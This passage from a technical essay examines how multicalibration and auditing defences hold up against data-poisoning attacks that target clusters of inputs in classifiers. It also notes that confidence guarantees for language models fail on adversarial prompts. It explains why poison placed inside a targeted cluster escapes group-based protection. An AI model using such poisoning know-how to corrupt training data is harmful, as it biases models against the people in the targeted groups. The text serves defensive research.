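The developer has to write the list before the attack, and a cluster that only the attacker has found will not be on it. Nothing in the theory prevents the developer from listing clusters too, because a group can be any set of inputs. The theory does limit how many groups the list can usefully contain and how small they can be. For a list of G groups, the proof requires roughly

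$$n\;\ge\;\frac{(1/\varepsilon^{2}+1)\,\ln(2G)}{2\varepsilon^{2}}$$

clean records, plus two terms that don't depend on the list. Because G appears only inside a logarithm, long lists are fairly cheap. With ε = 0.1, six groups require about 12,500 records, and adding 100 clusters raises this to about 27,000.

Greater precision requires far more records. With six groups and ε = 0.01, the formula gives more than 120 million. With the 20,667 records in the income data, ε can't be much below 0.09. The full theorem multiplies this error by about four, which gives 0.35. That is as large as white women's whole share of the data, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them at this sample size. The evidence that the algorithm works on real data comes from the experiments, where it did far better than the theorem guarantees.

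The defence also protects small groups less well, because the error ε is a fraction of the whole population. A group with 1% of the records can have an average error of 10 points when ε is only 0.001. The 100 clusters in the attacks on photographs averaged about 1% each. Protecting white women within each cluster would address the uneven errors left by the outside attack, but it would make the groups even smaller.

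The list also has to be independent of the poison, because clusters found with a network trained on the poisoned set might already reflect the attack. K-means needs no labels, so the developer could cluster a separate set of trusted inputs, using a network that never saw the suspect data, and then keep the centres fixed. Even if the developer's clusters matched the attacker's, listing them would protect each cluster only from poison outside it, and a cluster attack puts its poison inside the cluster it targets.

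*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) used clusters in this way for a different purpose, to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. It formed groups either by clustering the questions in an embedding space or by asking the model yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a question concerned mathematics. The groups named by yes-or-no questions are easier to understand and extend, but they require extra computation for every new question. With both kinds, it must be possible to tell which groups a question belongs to when the model is in use.

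Clusters helped only slightly there. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, a standard correction that ignores groups reduced the mean squared error of the confidence scores from 0.305 to 0.228. A multiaccurate correction over clusters reduced it to 0.224. An older multicalibration algorithm did worse, at 0.252, because it fitted the noise in small groups. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their guarantees don't hold for prompts written by an adversary.

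Using more groups does not always give better results. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* tested methods that reduce bias between chosen groups, and some choices of groups gave worse results than using no method at all. In some cases, the best way to help one set of groups was to apply the method to a different set.

### Groups that nobody has named

Kim and colleagues explain why a defence can't protect everyone by listing every possible group. The list would include groups of a single person, so the model would have to predict every person's label correctly, and no small sample contains enough information for that.

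Even a short list is an obstacle in practice. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue in *MCGrad* (2025) that companies seldom use multicalibration partly because someone has to specify the groups by hand. Sometimes the developer knows which groups matter but not who belongs to them. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows that proxies for group membership can still give useful guarantees.

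Other methods replace the list with a rule for finding groups. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) proves multiaccuracy for a whole class of functions. For a group that makes up a share s of the population, it bounds the average error per member by √(a/s), where a is a setting of the algorithm, so small groups again get weaker protection. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines the Reconcile procedure, which starts with no list. The procedure takes two models that disagree and forms each group from inputs on which their disagreement exposes an error.

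Both methods judge errors by the labels they are given, so they will find no errors in a cluster where the model has learned the attacker's labels. *Like Oil and Water* found that methods that look for neglected minorities without annotations can't tell legitimate minority examples from poison, so they may give the poison extra weight in training.

Kim and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using separate, correctly labelled data. Their theory allows for a model deliberately built to fail on one group, so it also covers a poisoned model. A simple learning algorithm, the auditor, searches the correctly labelled data for any pattern in the model's errors, and the method corrects the predictions wherever the auditor finds one. The auditor needs no annotations for race or sex.

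They tried this on a network that predicts gender from photographs and had been trained on ordinary unbalanced data, with no attack. On a balanced test set of 415 people, it misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women. After an audit with 855 labelled photographs, the rate fell to 12.5%, although the auditor received no annotations for skin colour. Such an auditor could in principle find a poisoned cluster that nobody had listed, if the cluster forms a simple pattern in the auditor's feature space and the trusted data contains enough of its members. A cluster with 1% of the population would have only eight or nine photographs among 855.

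The error rate varied somewhat with the feature space. The 12.5% came from using the features of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. The rate was 13.6% with features from the classifier's last layer and 17.0% with features from the layer before it. These percentages fit 11, 12 and 15 errors among 88 women, so the evidence for the autoencoder is slight. Kim and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder keeps information, such as skin colour, that a classifier trained only to predict gender may discard. A defender also has reason to prefer the autoencoder because poisoned labels cannot affect features learned without labels.
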